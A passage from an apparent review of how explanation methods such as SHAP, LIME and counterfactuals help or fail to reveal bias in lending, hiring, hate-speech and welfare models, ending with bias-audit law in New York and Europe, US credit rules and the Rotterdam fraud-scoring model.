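Their fairness audit theorem applies this to proxies. Suppose a proxy is strongly correlated with a legitimate input, and the two have similar importance on average across many training runs. An auditor who examines one trained model will find the proxy more important than the legitimate input about half the time. Two auditors who each train a model on the same data will reach opposite conclusions half the time. With three such proxies, the chance of getting all three right is one in eight. Refusal letters have the same problem when income and the share of it spent on debt are closely correlated, because the main reason in the letter may depend on the random numbers used in training.

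As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models, calculating the SHAP importance of each input in every model, and averaging the results. If the averages for two inputs are too close to separate, the auditor reports a tie. In simulated data, the order of two correlated inputs flipped 16% to 19% of the time with single models and 3% to 4% with averages over 25 models. The paper's summary gives a rate of less than 1% for 25 models, which these results do not support.

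The number of models needed depends on how close the two inputs are. To keep flips to about 5%, it is roughly

2.71 × (standard deviation of the difference)² / (average difference)²

where the difference is between the importance of the two inputs, and the standard deviation measures how much it varies between training runs. If the average difference is half the standard deviation, 11 models are enough. If it is 0.15 of the standard deviation, the auditor needs about 120. In a dataset on breast cancer, one pair that was about this close still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models.

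Caraker and colleagues' claim that SHAP-based audits for proxies are "provably unreliable" under correlation is too broad. Their theorem is about retraining, and they acknowledge that a fixed model has a single, reproducible ranking. An auditor who examines the model a bank uses will get the same ranking every time, apart from any sampling error in the SHAP values. The theorem applies if the auditor trains a copy, if the bank retrains its model every month, or if a regulator draws conclusions about a type of model from one example. Even in these cases, the inputs must be correlated and training must be able to produce different models. The rankings also become stable when one input clearly matters more than the other.

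Averaging over 25 models has a related limit. The average describes the models a bank might have trained, but the bank used only one of them to refuse the applicant. If that model relied on postcode, the bank cannot defend the refusal by showing that postcode and income tie in the average.

### Explanations that disagree about one model

Even without retraining, different explanation methods can disagree about the same model, which Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem in 2022. In the LIME example, the lender's score rises by 4 points per $1,000 of income but is flat above $50,000. This lender might refuse a loan to an applicant who earns $60,000 but has heavy debts. An attribution that compares the applicant with someone who earns $40,000 would count income strongly in the applicant's favour, because the higher income adds 40 points. A gradient would give income zero, because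 a slightly higher or lower salary would not affect the score. A counterfactual explanation would recommend paying off debt and not mention income.

None of these answers is wrong, because each addresses a different question: how the applicant differs from someone else, what a small change would do, and what would reverse the decision. An auditor can avoid this kind of conflict by choosing a question before choosing a method. Deck and colleagues similarly ask researchers to specify which method they use, which kind of fairness they mean, and how and whom the method is supposed to help.

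Disagreement between equally accurate models is harder to deal with. If a regulator would accept any of several models, it would also have to accept several different accounts of why applicants were refused. This is awkward for an applicant who wants to know the reason, but it may help an auditor looking for a fairer model. If one of the models relies less on postcodes, the lender cannot easily argue that it needs them for accuracy.

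Explanations can also be better for some people than for others. The surrogate from the first section matches a model's decisions for 95 of 100 applicants. If 80 of the 100 applicants belong to the majority and 20 to a minority, and four of the five mismatches are in the minority, the surrogate matches the model for 99% of the majority but only 80% of the minority. Deck and colleagues found few articles that considered this kind of unfairness, and few that compared how much refused applicants in different groups would have to change to get approved. Counterfactual explanations could show that refused applicants in one group typically miss the threshold by 5 points and those in another by 50, even if the two groups have equal approval rates.

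### Changing a person's sex or race

A common test for discrimination is to change the sex or race in someone's record, leave everything else alone and see whether the decision changes. American employment law relies on a similar idea. In 2020 the Supreme Court said the test for whether an employer acted because of someone's sex directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

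In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this test rests on a mistake about what sex and race are. One of their examples is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but within departments women did about as well as men, or slightly better. Women were more likely to have applied to departments that were hard to get into.

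Researchers who use causal models draw this as a diagram. Arrows lead from sex to choice of department and from department to admission, and another arrow leads directly from sex to admission. They treat the direct arrow as discrimination, and measure it by imagining that an applicant's sex changes while the department stays the same. This method assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could be changed without affecting the others.

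Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that social categories are modular, and compare sex with religion. A researcher might try to isolate the effect of being Catholic by holding constant whether people attend Mass and what they believe about the Pope. But those practices and beliefs are part of Catholicism, as hydrogen is part of water, so it makes little sense to treat them as its effects. Similarly, the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, so a researcher who holds choice of department constant removes part of what they wanted to test. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose that researchers first set out what makes up a social category, and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion, that social categories often do not allow a suitable counterfactual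 change.

An auditor cannot determine from a lender's formula alone which test for bias is right. Suppose a woman applying for a loan took two years off work to look after her children, and the formula subtracts points for gaps in employment. If the auditor changes "female" to "male" and leaves the gap, the score stays the same and the lender passes. But if the auditor regards such gaps as part of how women's lives differ from men's, the test should remove the gap too. The score then rises, and the lender fails.

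*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes three proposals that defend causal models by replacing race with something easier to isolate. Greiner and Rubin look at how the decision-maker perceives race, and Weinberger at signals of race. Sen and Wasow divide race into its constituents and test whether any of them causes worse treatment. These proposals fit a famous experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, because the researchers could change a name without changing anyone's race. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews than those with black-sounding names.

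Mossé and colleagues do not think these proposals go far enough, because they want to be able to say that race itself caused the treatment. They start with a bird trained to peck at anything red. Turning a red object blue also changes its particular shade, say from crimson to cyan, but we can still say that the bird pecked because the object was red. Red is a more general description of the shades. In the same way, they treat race as a general description of more specific facts, such as a person's appearance, ancestry and social position. They put race in one causal model and those facts in another, with a rule for translating between the two. In this framework, changing someone's race means changing the specific facts that make it up.

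The translation works only if different ways of making the change have nearly the same effect, as when the bird pecks at every shade of red. A lender's model may not meet this condition. If changing an applicant's name doesn't affect the score but changing the postcode lowers it by 20 points, there is no single "effect of race", and the auditor should report each change separately. Mossé and colleagues accept that someone still has to decide which facts make up race. The advantage of their framework is that the decision is written down, so other people can challenge it.

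*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids the assumption of modularity differently, by using "backtracking" counterfactuals. These keep all the causal mechanisms the same and change the earlier circumstances that would have had to be different for the person to belong to another group. The applicant's education and work history can then change along with their sex or race.

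Whatever race or sex may be, an auditor can change a value in a model's input, and if the output changes, the model depends on that value. The objection that such a test assumes a view of what race or sex is becomes much stronger when the output stays the same and someone concludes that there is no discrimination. It is also hard to avoid when the model has no input for race, because the auditor then has to choose which other inputs to change, and that choice depends on what the auditor takes race to consist of.

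### Relying on the owner's account

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that equal results can conceal unequal reasoning. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. The model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. Comparing approvals would reveal nothing. They therefore propose that explanations should follow the same pattern in both groups among people with the same relevant facts:

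P(explanation | relevant facts, group A) = P(explanation | relevant facts, group B)

Someone has to decide which facts are relevant, so the dispute about employment gaps applies to this condition too. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because an auditor cannot tell from observational data whether the condition holds unless they make assumptions about causes. That is a good reason not to treat an explanation as a certificate of fairness. But an auditor who can run the model can go beyond observational data by submitting the same application with only the group changed and comparing both the scores and the explanations. They would still need causal assumptions to say why the two groups' real applications differ.

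Many people never get that kind of access and must rely on what the lender gives them. Research reviewed by Deck and colleagues shows that a model's owner can make a discriminatory model's explanations look fair. A reassuring explanation from the owner is therefore weak evidence of fairness, however good the method behind it. Individual applicants are in the worst position. Deck and colleagues report a formal proof that a person who sees only one explanation from a remote system cannot detect that it is untrue.

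An auditor should therefore produce the explanations independently, using the model that makes the real decisions, and compare them with a count of those decisions. An explanation that counts against the owner deserves more weight, since the owner had no reason to invent it. Even then the auditor should check for overlapping inputs, because in the example with sex and title, the formula with an attribution of −30 for sex treated women no worse than the other three formulas did.

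## Tests of whether explanations reveal bias

An auditor who runs a lender's real model and produces the explanations independently may still overlook bias when reading them. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a model whose bias they already know. Some have planted a fault in the training data. Others have defined bias by a direct test, such as replacing a word for one group with a word for another, and checked whether explanations point to the same decisions as the test. One team instead used real credit records, where nobody knew the true causes of the gap between groups, and compared the features that explanation tools identified as causes with features chosen at random.

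### Faults that nobody suspects

In the husky experiment, once students saw LIME's explanations, most noticed that the classifier relied on snow. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations generally reveal such faults to people who do not know what to look for.

The researchers trained neural networks on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a meaningless signal to every image in one class, either a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on all the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images made it choose that class more than 85% of the time, and as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time.

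Heat maps highlighted the tag when the test images contained it. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a scale on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For the faulty hand networks, four heat-map methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag for clean networks, which did not rely on it, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that the network relied on it. The blurred background was harder to detect, even for someone testing for it.

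Another method, concept activation, measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user chooses. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they did not supply those concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish faulty networks from clean ones.

An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heat maps of such images would not reveal the fault, but their figures are less clear. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between the clean and faulty networks' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak by the researchers' own guide. The maps differed, but an auditor with a single network has no clean one to compare it with.

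In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether a computer could use such differences. For each kind of signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a separate program to judge, from the explanation of a single prediction, whether a faulty or a clean network had made it. When the signal was a small square in the corner, the program was right 80% of the time with heat maps and 89% with lists of the most influential training images (guessing would give 50%). It was still right 84% of the time with heat maps of pictures from the affected class that lacked the square.

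So the explanations contained evidence of the fault, often in patterns that people could not see. But the program had learned from the explanations of 140 networks, each labelled as faulty or clean. A real auditor would need a similar collection for every possible fault, so the method would be little help in finding faults that nobody has thought of.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some received a warning about possible false signals. These are the median ratings:

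| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who received both a warning and concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating below the midpoint. Heat maps and concept scores made unwarned participants more cautious about the faulty model than about the clean one, but not enough for them to reject it. The students in the husky experiment may have done better because both errors they saw fitted a fault that was easy to recognise.

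Unsuspected proxies cause the same problem in lending. A loan officer who doesn't know that "brand X" is a proxy for sex will see nothing wrong when an explanation lists it.

### Decisions that depend on a protected attribute

Auditors usually know which attributes the law protects. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, studied this easier situation in hate speech detection models, which may label a comment toxic partly because it mentions a particular group. They used comments that mentioned race, gender or religion, but excluded those with slurs because a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity.

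They measured the bias in each prediction by replacing the words that named a group:

unfairness = |P(original comment) − average P(comment with another group's words)|

Here P is the probability of the label the model gave the original comment. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 90% chance of being toxic, but 70% if the comment names Christians instead and 60% if it names Jews. The average for the other two groups is 65%, so the unfairness is 25 points.

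Wang and colleagues then checked whether predictions with high unfairness also had large attributions for the identity words. They tried 16 versions of common attribution methods. The best were those that delete a word to see how the output changes and those that measure how sensitive the model is to a word, ignoring the direction of the effect. For 4,000 predictions about comments that mentioned race, the half with the largest attributions by one such sensitivity measure had an average unfairness of 5.02 points, compared with 0.09 for the other half. A method's faithfulness did not determine how well it found biased predictions.

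This is a clear success, but the researchers began with a list of identity words. Anyone with that list and access to the model could replace the words and measure the bias directly. Deleting a word tests almost the same thing. Attributions might add more where a replacement would make no sense, such as changing a comment about a synagogue to refer to Christians.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applied a direct test of this kind to individual decisions. Barach trained logistic regressions on census data and ProPublica's COMPAS data, rather than hiring records, to stand in for hiring software. The census model received sex, race and whether the person was over 40. The audit replaced these with the values of the favoured groups and ran the model again. If the decision changed, Barach counted it as determined by the protected attributes.

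By this definition, protected attributes determined 8.0% of the census model's decisions. In 0.9% of all decisions, the model rejected someone it would otherwise have advanced. In the rest of the 8.0%, it advanced someone it would otherwise have rejected.

Barach compared several ways of finding the changed decisions. Each score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen changed decision above an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5:

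| Ranking decisions by | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Change in the model's score after the replacement | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the threshold | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected attributes' share of the total attribution | 0.265 |

The last method adds up the sizes of all the attributions and calculates how much of the total comes from protected attributes. It sounds reasonable but did worse than guessing. Two invented candidates, both women, show how it can fail when the threshold is 50 points:

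| | First candidate | Second candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 20 | 20 |
| Attribution to sex | −8 | −8 |
| Attribution to qualifications | −2 | +35 |
| Score | 10 | 47 |
| Sex's share of the total attribution | 80% | 19% |
| Score without the deduction for sex | 18 | 55 |

The deduction has a larger share for the first candidate, but she would be rejected even without it. The second candidate loses the job because of the deduction, although its share looks small beside her strong qualifications. The failure therefore comes from ignoring the threshold. Barach did not show that the size of the attributions to protected attributes is useless, and in this example that size is the same for both women.

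The high score for Barach's own method is less informative, because the same replacement produced the ranking and defined which decisions counted as changed. Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55% of the wrongly rejected candidates, compared with 6% if reviewers chose by group membership. But an auditor who has made the replacements already knows which 0.9% of decisions changed and could list them.

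This method's explanations are also incomplete. In Barach's worked example, a woman's score rose by 38.1 points after the replacement, but the attributions to sex, age and race account for only 21.5 of those points. The gap may exist because the attributions came from a linear model fitted to the scores.

Reversing every changed decision raised the impact ratio for sex from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.80. Barach attributes the rest of the gap to inputs such as education and working hours, which differ between men and women. The audit did not change those inputs, so it could find decisions that used sex directly but not those that used a proxy for it.

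### Causes of a gap between groups

Lenders face a harder problem because their models can have hundreds of inputs, none of them a protected attribute. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested tools from seven companies, as well as free ones including SHAP and LIME, for *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a collaboration between the research organisation FinRegLab and Stanford's business school. They trained credit models on records from a large American credit bureau. With the threshold set to keep defaults at about 5%, most of the models had an impact ratio of around 0.7 for racial and ethnic minorities.

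Each tool had to list the ten features most responsible for the gap. To check a list, the researchers resampled the applicants until a listed feature had the same distribution in both groups. If a tool blamed bankruptcies, for example, they gave both groups the same pattern of bankruptcies and calculated the impact ratio again. They then did this with randomly chosen features. The table shows the average rise in the impact ratio:

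| Model | One listed feature | One random feature | Three listed features | Three random features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Small neural network | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Large neural network | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The tools had a clearer advantage on the two complex models. A random feature is harder to beat in a small model, where each of the few features matters more. Tools that combined a feature's importance to the model with its correlation with race beat the random choice about 90% of the time, while tools that ignored importance did so only about half the time. One of the latter looked for features that predicted race without checking whether the credit model relied on them.

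Even a successful test did not prove that a listed feature caused the gap by itself. Applicants with bankruptcies also tend to have missed payments, so equalising one partly equalises the other. When the researchers changed only the listed features, the gap shrank by less. A listed feature is best treated as standing for a group of related features. The better tools often agreed on at least five of the ten features, and grouping related features removed much of the remaining disagreement.

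The tools agreed far less about individuals. When they suggested changes that could get a refused applicant a loan, two tools typically had no suggestion in common for 62% to 88% of applicants, depending on the model. Some of the differing suggestions may have been closely related, but the researchers did not check. Still, an auditor has better reason to rely on these tools to find patterns across many applicants than to advise one of them.

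Blattner and colleagues had to estimate applicants' race because the credit records did not include it. The data provider also hid the descriptions of some features, which kept the companies from using their knowledge of lending. Nobody knew the true causes of the gap, so the study could show that some tools did better than others, but not that any were right.

### Using explanations to choose or repair a model

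Two companies in the credit study recommended that lenders remove the features a tool had listed as behind a gap, then retrain the model. This did not significantly reduce the gap, and it often made the model much less accurate. A likely reason the gap remained is that the new model could get much the same information from the other features.

Automated searches worked better. One method trained models both to be accurate and to have a small gap, varying the weight on each goal to produce a range of alternatives. This did not require knowing which features had caused the gap. For a lender looking for a less discriminatory model, measuring the gap was more useful than explaining it.

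Wang and colleagues found something similar when they used explanations to choose between hate speech models. They ranked the models by average attribution to identity words in a sample of 200 or 500 comments, then compared this with ranking them by unfairness measured directly on the same sample. No attribution method consistently did as well as direct measurement, which ranked one class of models perfectly. The attributions also often took more computing power.

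They suggest that training a model to be fairer also changes its attributions, so attributions from different models are hard to compare. The four formulas with sex and title were an extreme example. Within one model, though, bias tended to be larger when attributions to identity words were larger.

Explanations were more useful during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for relying on identity words:

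total loss = error on the task + α × average attribution to identity words

The number α sets how strongly training discourages large attributions. The penalty consistently narrowed the difference between groups in how often the model missed hate speech, usually with little loss of accuracy. Its effect on other measures depended on the kind of bias and the attribution method. In 2020, Dimanov and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion about such penalties. Wang and colleagues think this is because Dimanov's team chose α for accuracy, whereas their own team chose it by checking fairness on a separate sample. The explanations guided what training changed, but the researchers still needed a direct measure of fairness to decide how strong to make the penalty.

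The penalty also affected later audits. When models were trained with attention-based attributions, which use the weights a language model gives to different words, these attributions became much worse at finding biased predictions. Methods that delete words could still find them. An auditor should therefore ask how a model was trained before choosing a method to check it.

These results are consistent with the failure in the credit study. When a lender drops a feature, the new model can use a substitute, and a credit file contains many. Wang and colleagues instead kept the identity words in the text and selected models whose measured results were fairer. A comment may also contain fewer substitutes for the word "Muslim" than a credit file does for a bankruptcy.

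### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

The tests so far have treated an explanation as equally reliable for everyone. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by measuring, for each group separately, how often surrogate models agreed with the model they imitated. They used census data, the records of law students and intensive-care patients, and data on reoffending.

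The agreement between LIME's explanations and a neural network trained on the census data differed by about 21 percentage points between men and women. On the law school data, the racial group with the lowest agreement was about 21 points below the average. On the hospital and reoffending data, the gaps between groups were under 3 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest.

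Such gaps can mislead an auditor who uses a surrogate to estimate demographic parity. If the error is the surrogate's output minus the real model's, then

gap in the surrogate − gap in the model = average error in group A − average error in group B

Suppose a bank approves 60% of group A and 36% of group B, a gap of 24 points. A surrogate that approves 60% of A and 46% of B matches the bank's rate for A but overstates its rate for B by 10 points. The surrogate's gap is only 14 points, so the bank looks fairer than it is. A surrogate with larger errors would still give the right gap if its average error were the same in both groups. An auditor with access to the bank's decisions can avoid the problem by calculating the gap directly from them.

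SHAP had no such gaps when it used every feature, because its attributions always add up to the model's score, however they divide it among the features. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues shortened SHAP's explanations to fewer features. Shortening is common in practice because datasets can have more features than most people would want to read about. The hospital data had 49.

The researchers also tried to reduce the gaps. Giving extra weight to cases that LIME's first attempt got wrong reduced them for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Training a decision-tree surrogate on equal numbers from each group mostly did not help. Making the original model fairer usually shrank the gaps but did not eliminate them.

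To estimate the harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who used a model and its explanations. Larger gaps in agreement led to larger gaps in how accurately the officer judged men and women. With 60,000 applicants a year, the simulation implied that unequal explanations would cause more than 200 wrong decisions. This number is only a rough illustration, because no real admissions officers took part and the assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from studies of a different task.

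### How people respond to explanations

Experiments with people have tested whether an explanation changes how fair a decision seems and whether it leads to fairer decisions. Binns and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied the first question in three experiments on automated decisions such as loan refusals. The style of explanation affected how just a decision seemed mainly when participants saw several styles. A refused applicant normally receives only one explanation, so such comparisons may exaggerate how much style matters outside the laboratory.

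Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked more than 160 online workers to judge the fairness of a model that predicted reoffending. Some styles of explanation were better at exposing problems with the whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in particular cases. Participants also considered some styles inherently less fair, and their responses depended on their existing views of algorithms. A low fairness rating could therefore reflect the model, the style of explanation or the participant.

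In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared models biased through a protected attribute with models biased through a proxy for one. Explanations helped participants recognise the first kind of bias but not the second. With both kinds, explanations tended to make participants agree more with the model's biased predictions. When the researchers told participants about the model's bias and the proxy's correlation with the protected attribute, participants recognised proxy bias more often and made fairer decisions.

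People may also make fairer decisions without getting better at spotting errors. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) asked participants to work out people's occupations from short biographies, with the help of AI recommendations and explanations that highlighted words in the text. Participants overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes when the highlighted words were obviously about gender and irrelevant to the job. They tended to follow the system, including its stereotyped mistakes, when the words seemed relevant to the job.

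The explanations did not help participants tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones in either case. Participants reacted to whether the highlighted words looked suspicious, which is a poor guide if a model relies on a proxy that looks legitimate. The fraud reviewers who tried eight versions of SHAP similarly became more confident but no more accurate.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people knew before they saw an explanation. The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues and by Goyal and colleagues give the best evidence, because each varied that knowledge while keeping the task the same. A warning helped in both, although in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment it helped only when combined with concept scores. The hate speech and credit studies fit this pattern, since their successful methods used a list of identity words or an estimate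 of each applicant's race.

The researchers also set different standards for success. Cardozo and colleagues asked only whether a computer could extract some information from an explanation, while Adebayo and colleagues wanted people to reject a faulty model. The credit tools had to do better than a random choice of features. Wang and colleagues compared explanations with a direct measurement of bias as ways to rank models, and the direct measurement did better. An explanation could easily pass the first of these tests and fail the last.

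The choice of comparison matters most when an auditor already knows the protected groups and can run the model, because counting decisions by group or changing an input may then answer the question with less work. Explanations can help more in a search for unknown proxies, but the evidence for them is weakest there. None of these experiments measured how many professional auditors could find a hidden proxy in a lending or hiring model.

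## Bias audits in law and in deployed systems

An auditor's access to a deployed system depends on what the law requires and what the organisation will hand over. New York City requires employers to publish results by group but not to explain their software. European law gives a person who is refused the right to an explanation, but not to figures about anyone else. Journalists who investigated welfare systems in Rotterdam and Amsterdam obtained both the models and data about the people the models scored.

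### Impact ratios in New York City

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

If the tool selects or rejects candidates, the auditor calculates the same impact ratio as in the first section. If it gives scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for all candidates:

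scoring rate = members of the group above the overall median / all members of the group

impact ratio = the group's scoring rate / the highest scoring rate of any group

The auditor does this for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The combinations matter because a tool could select half of all men, half of all women and half of each racial group, but only 40% of black women.

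Using the median can hide a larger disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 55 of the men and 45 of the women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for women at the interview stage is 0.25.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a low one. It also does not require the auditor to find out why a ratio is low, which the count alone cannot show.

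For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software helps with hiring decisions enough for the law to cover it. Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives another likely reason for missing reports, which is that an audit showing bias could attract a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may consider it safer to ignore the law than to publish the evidence. The published ratios are therefore probably better than average.

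In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144. His staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did not adequately review the bias audits it received, and that it has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

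### A right to an explanation in Europe

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Recent ECL's *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as case C-203/22.

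The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made. According to CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable a person to "understand and challenge the automated decision". This largely settled the argument over whether the GDPR's "meaningful information" meant only a general description of a system. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied but need not disclose its algorithm. If it claims part of the answer is a trade secret, it must give that part to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

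The Court thought a complex formula would not be a good enough explanation. It suggested a company might instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, in 2017.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds a right to ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, a category that includes many systems used in credit, hiring and welfare. The decision must significantly affect the person asking, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must clearly describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with a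 system's help, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it may be of little use to a refused borrower before December 2027. The postponed duties require developers to examine their training data for bias, but not to publish a measure such as an impact ratio.

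### Credit rules in the United States

American lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit, as they have since the 1970s, but the official advice on how to do it has changed. On 12 May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes Regulation B, withdrew 67 guidance documents. In one of them, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the CFPB had told lenders that the duty applied even if they used AI or other complex algorithms. Another, listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025), dealt with lenders' use of the sample refusal forms.

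The withdrawal did not change the statute or the regulation. A lender that uses a neural network still has to name its principal reasons, but it has less guidance on how specific they must be. NCLC (2025), a centre for consumer law, has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

The rules on disparate impact changed much more. When the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, it took the position, for the first time in nearly 50 years, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May 2026, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority. One of the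 others is SolasAI, which sells software for testing lending models for bias.

It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Mortgage lenders may still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, a separate law under which the Supreme Court recognised such claims in 2015. For most other loans, federal rules now require a lender to explain each refusal but not to justify a gap in approval rates between groups.

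### Why a person's own explanation is not enough

Suppose a lender refuses 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 50 from group B, and truthfully tells all 80 people that their debts were too high. The lender has approved 60% of group A and 20% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.33. An investigator who had only the refusal letters could not calculate that ratio. The letters would show 40 refusals in each group, all for the same reason, but not how many people the lender approved.

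CK's rights have the same limit. The explanation she won concerns how Dun & Bradstreet used her own data. It could reveal a wrong address or an unreasonable criterion, and she could challenge either. It would not show her how the company had scored men with similar finances, since she has no right to see their records.

### What journalists obtained from Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a trained model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model, which gave each person a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some only had to provide documents such as bank statements. Investigators went into the homes of others, where they reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes.

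Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent nearly two years obtaining the system and published its findings with the magazine WIRED in March 2023. It obtained the source code, a list of the inputs and the city's own evaluations through public records requests. The city released the model itself when it faced possible court action, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of the WIRED article. The city refused to release the training data and instead sent charts summarising each input, but it accidentally included the underlying records of more than 12,000 people, without their names, in the same file.

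The journalists did not get the labels showing which of these people had broken the rules, so they could see whom the model flagged but not how often it was wrong about each group.

### Reading Rotterdam's model

The model combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, and used 315 inputs. Nobody could follow all those trees at once, but the journalists learned a good deal from the list of inputs and the code:

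- Race was not an input, but sex and age were, and about 20 inputs concerned language. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights had found that selecting people as high risk because of their language was indirect discrimination by origin.
- Caseworkers' opinions supplied 54 inputs, including judgments about a person's appearance.
- The code turned a caseworker's written comment into a 1 and a blank field into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.
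- Half the people had a 0 as the code for their language, and the city did not know what it meant.
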